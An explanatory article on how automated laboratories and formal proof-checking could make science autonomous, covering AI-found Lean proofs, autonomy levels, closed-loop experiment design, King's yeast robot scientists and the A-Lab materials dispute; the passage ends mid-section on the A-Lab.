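# How automated laboratories, robot testing and real-world deployment could make research in the physical sciences autonomous

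## Why research can be automated sooner in some fields than in others

In autonomous research, machines choose the experiments, carry them out and interpret the results, while people set the goal and rarely step in. AI systems can already work this way for long stretches in mathematics and computing, where a whole project may consist of text and code. Experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and engineering are physical, so the AI needs equipment to run them. This equipment is often a self-driving laboratory, in which machines run experiments and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. How far research can run without people therefore depends not only on the AI but also on what the field studies, what feedback it provides and how results can be checked. This view is called domain-conditioned autonomy.

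### A theorem and a compound

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step of a mathematical argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof of this kind as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

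A computer can check a short formal proof in seconds, and checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day. The communities behind the Lean language and its main library, Mathlib, certified the result on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, in a form that experts had already vetted. Several checking programs, written in different languages, had accepted the proof. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted it after a five-hour run.

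Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of another long-open conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. The conjecture concerns which polynomials a computer can evaluate efficiently. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

Suppose an AI system proposes a recipe for a new battery material. A person or machine has to weigh the powders, mix them, heat them for hours and put the product in an X-ray instrument, then work out which crystal structures could have produced the pattern. If the synthesis fails, the recipe may be wrong, but damp powder, a badly calibrated furnace or a misread pattern would look much the same, whereas Lean's error message for a rejected proof points to a line in a file. Other laboratories that want to check the result have to make their own sample. Even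 an apparent success can be contested. For example, other chemists disputed the new materials reported by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California.

Checking mathematics can also require a powerful computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how his own machine ran out of memory while checking the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He had to borrow a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But anyone with such a computer can run the same check on the same proof, and no one has to be present while it runs.

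### The claim and the levels of autonomy

*AutoResearch AI* (May 2026), a survey by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Stanford, Microsoft Research and other institutions, predicts that scientific autonomy will be "domain-conditioned rather than universal". Computational fields may reach fuller automation first because their code, proofs and datasets are already machine-readable, so a computer can run, replay and check them. Other fields will follow as automated laboratories, embodied testing and real-world deployment become more reliable and scalable. Embodied testing means testing a robot or its control software through repeated physical trials, with resetting and scoring automated as far as possible. In real-world deployment, a fleet or installation in ordinary use, such as driverless cars on public roads, produces records that also serve as evidence for improving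 it.

The survey rates autonomy from L0 to L4 according to who controls the work, who carries it out and who validates the result.

| Level | Control | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | People | People | People |
| L1 | People | People, with AI help in searching, summarising and drafting | People |
| L2 | People set the agenda and decide which lines of work continue | AI does substantial parts | People |
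| L3 | AI coordinates; people supervise and handle exceptions | AI | AI, with people stepping in when the work becomes uncertain |
| L4 | AI | AI | AI, subject to institutional oversight and later audit |

The important boundary is between L2 and L3, and automating more stages of research is not enough to cross it. The AI Scientist, a well-known system for machine-learning research, generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, drafts a paper and reviews it. The survey still places it at L2 because people have to judge whether the result is valid and new. The survey assigns each system the lowest level consistent with what the system has demonstrated, which helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that a system can do research unaided because it takes part in every stage.

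A single number leaves out a good deal, though. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of physical experiments run by learning systems, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead ask which of six decisions people have handed over: bringing the sample and instrument together, preparing the sample, selecting the next experiment, choosing how to measure, interpreting the signal and confirming the claim. These don't have to be handed over in a fixed order. A scripted robot can prepare and measure samples all night while a person makes every scientific choice. In another lab, an algorithm might pick each experiment and a graduate student carry it out. Both might count as L2, yet they need quite different improvements.

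### Five conditions that differ between fields

The same AI agent can reach different levels in different fields, and *AutoResearch AI* traces the difference to five conditions.

One factor is whether researchers can manipulate what they study. Chemists can change a recipe, but climate scientists cannot rerun the last century with half the carbon dioxide, so they have to experiment on a numerical model. How well the model matches the real atmosphere remains uncertain.

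The cost and speed of feedback vary even more widely. A programmer can test code in seconds for almost nothing, while a clinical trial can take years. Self-driving laboratories fall in between. One that was used to search for a catalyst that makes hydrogen from water ran 688 experiments unattended in eight days. That is about one every seventeen minutes, which is very fast for chemistry.

Research is also easier to automate when the intermediate states can be observed. A program can log every variable at every step, so an agent can find where a calculation went wrong. A powder in a furnace is harder to observe, and unless the laboratory can measure it during heating, the chemist learns only what came out at the end.

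Fields also differ in whether researchers can undo their actions. A programmer can restore the previous version of a file after a bad change, but a microscopist whose beam has damaged the specimen needs another specimen, which may not be available.

The last condition is who is responsible if a result is wrong. The owner of a program that sorts a list wrongly corrects it, but if a recommended dose harms a patient, the doctor, the hospital and the regulator all have to account for it. For this reason, automated medical systems have advanced furthest in searching and summarising evidence, while people still make the decisions about patients.

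The survey's forecast depends on better equipment relaxing these conditions, and some are more likely to be relaxed than others. Robots that work through the night make feedback cheaper, extra sensors show what happens during an experiment, and cheap spare samples make irreversible steps less of a problem. But better equipment does not make events in the Earth's atmosphere repeatable or take over a doctor's legal responsibility. Chemistry and materials science, where cost, speed and visibility are large parts of the problem, should therefore follow mathematics sooner than medicine or climate science.

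That is roughly the order in which the survey placed the fields in May 2026:

| Field | Placement in May 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Computational and formal sciences | Highest of all; L2 in favourable settings | Choosing problems that matter, judging significance, knowing when to stop |
| Chemistry and materials | Advanced L2, with the strongest systems approaching L3 | Physical synthesis, moving protocols between laboratories, unused negative results |
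| Physical sciences and engineering | Advanced L2 | Calibration drift, differences between instruments, measurement uncertainty |
| Robotics | Advanced L2 | The sim-to-real gap, meaning the difference between performance in simulation and in the physical world |
| Biology and biomedicine | Middle to advanced L2 | Variation between cells, organisms and laboratories |
| Earth and environmental sciences | Selective to advanced L2 | No way to intervene on the Earth or rerun it |
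| Medicine and clinical research | Early to middle L2 | Patient safety, regulation, liability |
| Economics and social sciences | Early to middle L2 | Establishing causes, interpreting institutions |

No field had reached a robust L3, by this account, and that included mathematics.

The survey's L2 rating for the formal sciences predates the mathematics of autumn 2026, and part of it now looks out of date. At L3, unlike L2, people no longer need to verify each step routinely, and a Lean check removes that work. The need for step-by-step guidance has also fallen. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the news and commentary, that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof, however, took months of repeated, expert-guided work by Alpöge and Claude. The survey kept the formal sciences at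 L2 mainly because of weakness in choosing consequential problems and recognising which results matter. The Riemann hypothesis does not test that ability, since mathematicians had agreed on its importance long before any AI existed. Formal mathematics now seems to meet the L3 standard in execution and in much of validation, but control remains largely with people.

### One round of a closed loop

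The closest laboratory equivalent to this kind of automatic checking is a closed loop, in which a system chooses an experiment, runs it, measures the result and chooses the next one without a person having to act between rounds.

A chemist might want to raise the yield of a reaction, which is the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the maximum the starting material could give. The chemist sets up a campaign, a series of experiments run toward one stated goal within limits that people set. Here the goal is the highest yield, and the limit might be 100 runs. The chemist also defines the design space, the set of recipes the system may choose from. It might allow temperatures between 40 and 120 °C, any of six solvents, and up to 50 milligrams of catalyst. The loop then runs as follows.

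1. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the yield of each recipe in the design space and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
2. An algorithm picks the recipe to try next.
3. Control software translates the recipe into commands for pumps, heaters and robot arms.
4. The machines mix the chemicals and run the reaction.
5. An instrument measures the product, and software converts the signal into a yield.
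6. The software checks whether the run was valid, adds it to the record and refits the model.

The cycle can run many times without failing and still produce no results that a chemist should believe. Xu and colleagues distinguish three conditions that must hold, which they call closures.

Operational closure means that the machines carried out the experiment the plan called for. Suppose the software orders 50 milligrams of catalyst but a partly clogged feeder delivers 30. The commanded condition is 50 milligrams and the realised condition is 30. The observed condition depends on the sensors. A balance under the vessel would reveal the shortfall, but a camera pointed at the robot arm might show a normal movement. If the record stores only the command, the model will wrongly associate 50 milligrams with a poor yield.

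Epistemic closure means that the result changes what the system's model predicts or which experiment it runs next. This can fail even when every run is flawless. Suppose the chemist wants to know which of two mechanisms drives the reaction, and both predict the same yields at high temperature but different yields at low temperature. An algorithm that looks only for high yields may do all its runs at high temperature, where it will find a good recipe but no evidence about which mechanism is right.

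Evidential closure means having a record and independent checks that are enough to support the scientific claim. A typical failure is to run 100 recipes, report the best result, 81%, and stop. When measurements carry some error, the highest of 100 results is likely to be inflated by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for new evidence that was not used to pick the best recipe. Measuring the same vial again is not enough, because a mistake in preparing the vial affects both measurements. Making a new batch tests whether the recipe works again, and using a different instrument may catch the first instrument's errors, though the two can still share a fault.

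These failures need different repairs, but a single score cannot distinguish them. A low yield, for example, may come from a clogged feeder or a badly chosen recipe. Xu and colleagues propose labelling each run in the record as a valid positive, a valid negative, inconclusive, an execution failure or censored (the instrument could only place the value within a range). A laboratory that advertises thousands of experiments has reported only how many runs it attempted. Xu and colleagues also propose that laboratories count attempted runs, valid runs, candidate claims and confirmed claims separately.

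Formal mathematics gets much of this with little effort. The code that the computer checks is the code in the file, so there is no equivalent of the clogged feeder. But the formal statement may not match the claim in words. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right in Lean but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, he counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results, on the equations of fluid flow, did not match the written argument. A human reader has to compare the formal statement with the claim, although an expert can do this quickly for many theorems.

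### Choosing the next experiment

Step 2 of the loop, picking the next recipe, matters most where experiments are expensive. A system that can afford only 100 runs needs a rule for choosing which of thousands of recipes to try.

A common choice is Bayesian optimisation, a method that picks the next experiment by weighing its predicted result against the uncertainty of that prediction. Its best-known rule uses a quantity called expected improvement. Let f* be the best yield so far, and let the model's prediction for a new recipe be a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the new recipe beats f*, the improvement is the difference between the two. If it does not, the improvement is zero, since the chemist simply keeps the old recipe. Averaging the improvement over the bell curve gives

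EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, which equals the model's probability that the new recipe beats the best so far, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. The first term grows with the predicted yield. The second grows with the uncertainty of the prediction, because an uncertain recipe might turn out far better than expected, while a bad result wastes only one run.

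Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, and the model predicts 72 ± 1% for candidate A and 65 ± 12% for candidate B.

- For A, z = (72 − 70)/1 = 2, so EI = 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054, or about 2.0.
- For B, z = (65 − 70)/12 = −0.42, so EI = −5 × 0.338 + 12 × 0.366, or about 2.7.

The method tries B, although most people would probably have picked A, which is almost certain to improve on 70. B will fall short about two times in three, but when it beats 70, it does so by eight percentage points on average, against two for A, so its expected improvement is larger.

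The result then feeds into the next round. If B gives 81%, that becomes the new f*, the expected improvement from A drops to almost zero, and the search moves into the region around B. If B gives 58%, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and reduces their uncertainty, and A becomes the better choice because its expected improvement is still about 2.0.

The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates its uncertainty. If the model had been overconfident and predicted 65 ± 3 for B, the expected improvement would have been about 0.06, and the system would have chosen A. The method is also limited to the design space, so if the best solvent is a seventh one that the chemist left off the list, it will not be found however many rounds are run.

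A clogged feeder can also mislead the search. Suppose B would have given 81% if made correctly, but the feeder delivered too little catalyst and the instrument recorded 58%. Unless the software marks the run as an execution failure, the model lowers its predictions for everything near B, and the search may use its remaining runs elsewhere.

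## Robot scientists that study yeast

The longest-running effort to automate experimental biology has mostly used baker's yeast. Ross King, a computer scientist, and his colleagues began it at Aberystwyth University in Wales in the early 2000s, and it continues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They build self-driving laboratories that they call robot scientists. The software proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, runs the experiment with robots and interprets the result. A robot scientist produces statements about the cell that may be true or false, such as which gene is responsible for which reaction, whereas the chemist's loop in the last section was used to find the recipe with the highest yield.

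### How Adam matched genes to enzymes

A yeast cell depends on a large network of chemical reactions. Most of these reactions need an enzyme, a protein that speeds the reaction up, and a gene carries the instructions for making that enzyme. For some reactions, biologists know that yeast must have an enzyme but don't know which gene encodes it. King's group built a robot called Adam, commissioned at the end of 2005, to find the genes for these "orphan" enzymes.

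Adam's software worked from a model of about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that the cell's reactions make and consume. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* describes how the group wrote the model as logical facts, such as which enzyme a gene encodes and which molecules that enzyme converts into others. A program can deduce from these facts whether a cell could make everything it needs from a given set of nutrients. If removing a reaction leaves no route to an essential product, the cell should grow badly.

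Orphan enzymes are gaps in this model. To fill them, the software used abduction, inferring a fact that would explain what is already known. The *Supporting Online Material* for the Adam results describes how, for each orphan enzyme, the software looked up genes that encode the same type of enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Similar genes probably descend from a common ancestor and often still do the same job.

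For example, yeast needs an enzyme called 2-aminoadipate transaminase to make lysine, an amino acid. Adam's database contained only one gene for it, from the rat. Three yeast genes (YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W) resembled the rat gene, which gave three hypotheses about which gene codes for the enzyme in yeast.

If one of these genes does encode the enzyme, deleting it should change how yeast responds to molecules near that step of the pathway. The software listed the metabolites within two reactions of the enzyme and checked which ones the laboratory had. There were three, including lysine and 2-aminoadipate. Adam then grew ordinary yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without the added metabolite. Roughly speaking, the test was whether this difference of differences was zero:

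D = (deletion strain with metabolite − deletion strain without) − (ordinary strain with metabolite − ordinary strain without)

Each term measures growth. If the gene is unrelated to the enzyme, the metabolite should affect both strains equally and D should be near zero.

Biologists had already found most of the deletions with obvious effects, so any difference was likely to be small. Adam therefore grew 24 copies of each of the four combinations, filling a plate of 96 tiny wells, and spread the copies around the plate so that a warm edge would not favour one combination. At least every half hour, instruments measured the cloudiness of each well, which rises as yeast multiplies. The robots could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, each pairing a strain with a growth medium and lasting up to five days.

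Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. In 18 cases, the growth difference had a probability below 5% of arising by chance, the usual statistical threshold. The researchers then searched the literature by hand and found that other biologists had already published good evidence for five of the 18, which was missing from Adam's database. One more was probably wrong, which left 12 new findings.

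The researchers also checked the lysine enzyme directly by purifying the proteins made by the three candidate genes and measuring their activity in the test tube. All three worked. One was already in the literature, so this check covered only two of the 12 new findings. The evidence for the other ten is sequence similarity and growth curves.

The probable mistake concerned a gene called BCY1. Adam's software had predicted that it encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, and all 11 metabolites tested affected strains with and without the gene differently. The statistical evidence was among the strongest of the 20 cases. But BCY1 encodes part of a switch that controls other enzymes, and losing the switch could produce the same growth pattern. The model contained reactions but no controls on them, so the software could not account for this possibility, however many times the experiments were repeated.

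People supplied Adam with materials and took away the waste. The robot could run for a few days without help, though the group advised having a technician nearby. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) add in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that people were still better at noticing flawed plates and faulty instruments, and that the robot was not yet as cost-effective as human scientists.

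### Choosing tests that separate hypotheses

When several hypotheses could explain the same thing, the useful tests are those for which they predict different results. King's group had already worked on choosing such tests, using an earlier, partly automated robot described in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). The robot received yeast strains that each lacked one gene, and its software had to work out which step in the pathway for making certain amino acids each strain had lost.

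Suppose a pathway has four steps, A → B → C → D → E, and yeast needs E to grow. One step is broken, and all four are equally likely to be the faulty one. Adding C to the medium bypasses the first two steps, so the strain will grow if the fault is in either of those and fail to grow if it is in the third or fourth. Either result rules out half the hypotheses, and one more test, with B or D, identifies the broken step. Adding E would be useless, because the strain would grow under all four hypotheses.

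The best order also depends on price. If C costs £10 and the others cost £1 each, starting with C brings the total to £11. Starting with B costs £1 and identifies the fault a quarter of the time. Otherwise the robot runs D next, after which half of all cases are still unresolved and need C. The average total is then £1 + £0.75 + £5 = £6.75.

The 2004 software made this kind of calculation for each candidate test. It ran the test with the lowest expected total cost, discarded the hypotheses that the result contradicted and started again. This method cost a third as much as always running the cheapest test and a hundredth as much as choosing tests at random, and it was competitive with people. The group could score the software because biologists already knew the answers. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* calls this a "rediscovery task" and lists the eight genes and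 nine metabolites that were suitable and available. Adam later repeated the task with full automation and did slightly better.

Expected improvement, the rule used in the last section, would not work here because it chooses experiments that might give high readings, and a well in which nothing grows can be as informative as one full of yeast.

### Eve and Genesis

The group's second robot, Eve, looks for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes a cheap way to find compounds that harm a parasite but not its human host. The researchers replaced yeast's gene for DHFR, an enzyme that cells need to grow, with the human version in one strain and with versions from malaria parasites in others. The strains grew together in the same well, and fluorescent markers showed how well each one grew. A promising compound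 slows the strains with the parasite enzyme but not the strain with the human one. Building each test of this kind took one person about a month and cost about $15,000.

Eve works in three stages. It first screens a random sample of a compound library. It then retests the apparent hits at several concentrations, because large screens produce many false positives. Finally, software fits a model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure and picks further compounds to test, favouring those with high predicted activity and high uncertainty, an approach close to Bayesian optimisation. In a trial of all three stages, Eve screened 4,800 compounds from a library of 14,400, then tested three rounds of 96 compounds chosen by the model.

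Williams and colleagues simulated many campaigns using stored results from the full library to find out whether this selection saves money. The best policy was to test between a third and a half of the compounds and accept missing some hits.

The main drug finding in the 2015 paper, however, did not depend on the learned model. Eve had screened about 1,600 existing drugs and retested the hits. One of them, TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer treatment, acted against DHFR from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The researchers confirmed this by testing the enzymes directly. Halving the parasite enzyme's activity took 0.16 micromoles of the drug per litre, while halving the human enzyme's activity took more than 165. This is good evidence of an effect on the enzyme, but it is still far from clinical trials.

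People chose the diseases, built the tests, defined the learning problem and started some of the programs by hand between stages. Eve also had no equipment for making new compounds, so it could test only those already in stock.

Later the group used Eve for basic biology again. Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning*, worked on a model of how yeast switches from consuming sugar to consuming alcohol. According to *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024), the resulting model had 92 more genes and 1,048 more interactions than earlier ones. But Eve could measure only growth. A growth curve carries little information about a model with hundreds of parts, because any of them might be wrong when a prediction fails.

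The group designed its third robot scientist, Genesis, to deal with this. It is meant to run 1,000 miniature bioreactors, measure about 100 metabolites and the activity of about 6,000 genes in the cells, and start 1,000 hypothesis-testing cycles a day. Most biology laboratories have fewer than ten comparable reactors. In 2024 Genesis had 12, and the gene-activity measurements and much of the software were unfinished, so the project had not yet reached its aim of being a hundred times more cost-effective than a human scientist.

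### Yeast, logic and a language model

The group's newest system runs partly on Eve. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, and Chalmers announced them on 30 September. The system divides the work between two kinds of AI because language models are flexible but unreliable at strict logic. Logic software generated the hypotheses, and a language model turned them into experiments.

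The logic software began with about 60,000 facts about yeast from public databases, including what happens when particular genes are deleted. Among these facts, it found 735 patterns shared by several deletion strains. A regression then linked the patterns to existing measurements of amino acid levels in 4,678 deletion strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, each connecting the level of an amino acid with a trait. For example, strains sensitive to lithium tend to contain little arginine, which suggests that adding arginine should protect yeast from lithium.

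The system prioritized the hypotheses with the strongest statistical links. For each one, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote an explanation and several versions of an experimental plan. A second GPT-4o agent chose the best version, and a third converted it into a file the laboratory's machines could read. If the file failed an automatic check, the third agent regenerated it, up to three times. The software also selected a control, an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the trait. If the control had the same effect as the tested amino acid, the effect was not specific.

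Each hypothesis had its own plate, with about ten wells for each condition. The yeast grew for 20 hours, after which a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass, measured the metabolites inside the cells. Across the study it analysed 976 samples, of which 336 were there to check the instrument. The software then fitted an equation of this form to the growth data:

log(growth) = a + b × stress + c × dose + d × (stress × dose)

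Stress is 1 in wells with the harmful chemical and 0 in the others, and dose is the concentration of the added amino acid. The coefficient b measures the harm done by the chemical alone, and c measures the effect of the amino acid alone. The hypothesis is about d, which is positive if the amino acid protects the yeast and negative if it makes the chemical more harmful.

| Compound added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific? |
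|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate (follow-up) | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
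| Proline (from stored data) | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect | No |

Only two of the first seven predictions had the right direction. The clearest success was the prediction about arginine and caffeine. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53%, and each millimole of arginine per litre reduced it by a further 19% beyond what the two did separately. At five millimoles per litre, this extra reduction compounds to about 65%. Alanine, the control, also made caffeine more harmful, but by 32% at the same concentration, so the effect was stronger with arginine but not unique to it.

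Glutamate made spermine more harmful, as predicted, but the amount of glutamate inside the cells did not rise. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that the cells convert the glutamate into another substance that causes the added harm. Without the mass spectrometer, the result would have seemed to confirm the original explanation.

The system also used one result to choose another experiment. A regression on the data from the formic acid experiment ranked the metabolites associated with better growth, and the system tested the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate, which Adam had also used years before. It gave partial protection, about 7% per millimole, which Brunnsåker and colleagues describe as a new finding. The evidence is weaker than for caffeine. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, which can distort their combined effect, and the summary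 of results records a fall in aminoadipate inside the cells, whereas the hypothesis required a rise.

The last hypothesis needed no new experiment because the database already contained the relevant measurements from the aminoadipate test, in which proline was the control. Those measurements did not support the prediction.

In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) calls the system a closed-loop laboratory. It does not quite meet the definition used here, because people had to act between rounds. They reviewed every plan for safety, moved some plates between machines and carried files between computers that were not connected. They also prepared the stock solutions and reference samples. Brunnsåker and colleagues argue that further automation could take over the transfers and perhaps the safety review. The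 language model also limited the system, because it sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong when the researchers tried hypotheses that combined several conditions.

### From yeast to other organisms

Yeast suits this method unusually well. It is small and cheap to grow, and in one Chalmers experiment run on Eve it doubled about every 1.7 hours. A machine can track its growth by shining light through the well. Biologists have described its genome thoroughly, modelled its metabolism in detail and built frozen collections of strains that each lack one gene. Yeast can also stand in for organisms that are hard to keep in a laboratory, as it did for the malaria parasite in Eve's tests.

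Even so, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) warn in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* that slight differences in starting conditions or sampling time can change the results of yeast experiments considerably. They used Eve to study a gene of unknown function that they had chosen themselves. They had not measured how much sugar was left in the wells, so they could not completely rule out that the two strains were at different stages of growth when sampled. Eve's wells were also so small that the researchers had to pool 96 of them for one sample. One model predicted the direction of changes in gene activity correctly only about a fifth of the time, and the other only 2% of the time.

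All of this is harder with mammalian cells. Many take about a day to divide, so an experiment that takes one night with yeast may take a week or more, with more chances for contamination. The cells also change over time in culture, and ingredients such as animal serum vary from batch to batch. Two laboratories can follow the same protocol with nominally the same cell line and still be studying somewhat different cells. Xu and colleagues point out that a change in a signal may come from the specimen, the apparatus or the measurement. The specimen is more likely to be the cause with mammalian cells than with yeast from a freezer.

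Robots can do the physical work in at least some cases. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review, describes a 2022 system that kept mammalian cells alive through long experiments without contamination and tested 143 sets of conditions for turning them into retinal cells. Its task was to find good conditions, not to decide between explanations. *Virtual cells*, an October 2026 review of computer models of cells, finds that fully reproducible systems in which such a model chooses experiments and learns from the results "remain rare".

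Automation reduces the variation that comes from different people doing the pipetting, but it cannot by itself show that a result holds elsewhere. In the 2026 yeast study, ten wells on one plate could show variation between wells but not between days or laboratories. To test whether the result holds elsewhere, another laboratory would have to repeat the experiment with its own cells.

Robot scientists are even further from experimenting on whole animals. Adam used 96 wells to test one gene with one metabolite, and the same design in mice would need 96 animals, months of breeding and ethical approval. Sparkes and colleagues hoped to move on to *C. elegans*, a more realistic next step because the worm is only about a millimetre long and fits in a well. But Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtual Laboratories* that a robot scientist for any new discipline requires substantial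 new automation.

### Are the discoveries too small to matter?

None of these findings has changed biology. King called Adam's results modest but real (Strickland, 2009, *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*). A deeper objection, which goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, is that a machine cannot originate anything. People supplied Adam's model, its databases and the form of its hypotheses, so perhaps the answers were already implicit in these. Some critics suggested "laboratory assistant" as a better name than "robot scientist".

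Sparkes and colleagues reply, fairly, that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. The chemist's algorithm chose only the settings of each experiment, whereas Adam's software chose which gene to connect with which enzyme and which metabolite would test the connection. An answer can also be implicit in a database without anyone having found it. Biologists had studied the lysine enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it.

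Both systems still chose from a narrow range of hypotheses. Every hypothesis from Adam had the form "this gene encodes that enzyme", and the 2026 experiments all tested whether a nutrient changes resistance to a stress. The newer system ranked its hypotheses by the strength of a statistical association, which is a poor guide to whether biologists would care about the answer.

A better defence of small discoveries, suggested by Genesis, is that a thousand a day could add up to something important if each one is cheap and corrects part of a model that many biologists use. But they would have to be right, and checking them would become the bottleneck. Adam's campaign covered only 20 hypotheses, and even then direct enzyme tests covered just two of its 12 new findings. At a thousand cycles a day, machines would also have to do most of the checking, using fresh cultures and a second kind of measurement.

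## The A-Lab and the dispute over the materials it made

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory that the University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate in Berkeley, California. It makes inorganic materials, mostly oxides and phosphates, by mixing powders and baking them. In November 2023 its team reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group of chemists in Princeton and London examined the same data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They praised the robotics but objected to how the team and its software had interpreted the X-ray measurements, and to what the team had counted as a new material.

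### Choosing targets from calculated energies

Physicists can estimate the energy of a crystal from the arrangement of its atoms using density functional theory. Public databases such as the Materials Project hold these calculations for huge numbers of crystals, many of which nobody has made. To find the ones worth trying to make, chemists check whether the atoms could lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds.

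Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy 100 millielectronvolts (meV, a unit suited to single atoms) per atom below that of the separate elements. A calculation suggests a second compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over. Since only half the atoms would be in AB, this mixture would have an energy of −50 meV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −40 meV per atom, it lies 10 meV above the mixture and should tend to decompose into it. At −60 meV per atom, A₃B would be more stable than the mixture.

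The convex hull is the boundary formed by lines joining the most stable compounds on a graph of energy against composition. It marks the lowest energy that the atoms can reach at each composition. A compound's energy above the hull is the energy it would release by decomposing, which is zero for a compound on the hull.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, started with compounds that the Materials Project database listed as purely theoretical and that lay on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. They cross-checked these against a similar database from Google DeepMind. They then excluded compounds of only two elements, compounds with toxic, radioactive or very rare elements, and compositions that already appeared in a large collection of published recipes or in a standard handbook. Of the 432 that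 remained, 146 looked stable in air at furnace temperatures. The researchers selected 58 of these whose ingredients were easy to get. A program did most of the filtering, but people wrote the criteria and made the final selection.

### Thirteen samples to make one compound

One of the targets was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The A-Lab's software chose the precursors, the powders that supply each element, using 33,343 recipes that other programs had extracted from about 24,000 papers. Its first suggestion is always the most common precursor for each element. It then borrows precursors from known materials that resemble the target, much as a chemist would. A second model, trained on the same literature, predicts the furnace temperature. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the software produced four recipes, all at 1,100 °C, with different combinations of calcium compounds, iron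 oxides and ammonium phosphates.

A person loads the vials, crucibles and bottles of powder before a campaign begins. A robot then weighs out the powders and mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes. The slurry dries in a crucible, and a second robot arm puts the crucible into one of four furnaces, each of which holds up to eight crucibles. The furnace keeps the sample at the chosen temperature for four hours. When the sample has cooled, a shaker grinds it to powder, and a third arm loads the powder into an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.

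The scan uses X-ray diffraction. A crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. Each strong reflection appears as a peak in the scan. The peak's angle depends on the spacing of the layers, and its strength depends on which atoms are in them. A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so one scan picks up every peak. Each crystalline substance, or phase, has its own pattern of peaks, and a scan of a mixture shows the patterns of all its phases overlaid.

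A neural network identifies the phases present by comparing the scan with reference patterns, most of them from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. A hundred versions of the network vote on the result. A second program then performs a Rietveld refinement, adjusting the dimensions and amounts of the proposed crystals until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The researchers had given the A-Lab no measurements of its targets, so the software used a pattern calculated from each target's predicted structure. If the target makes up more than half of the sample by weight, the software counts the recipe as a success and moves on.

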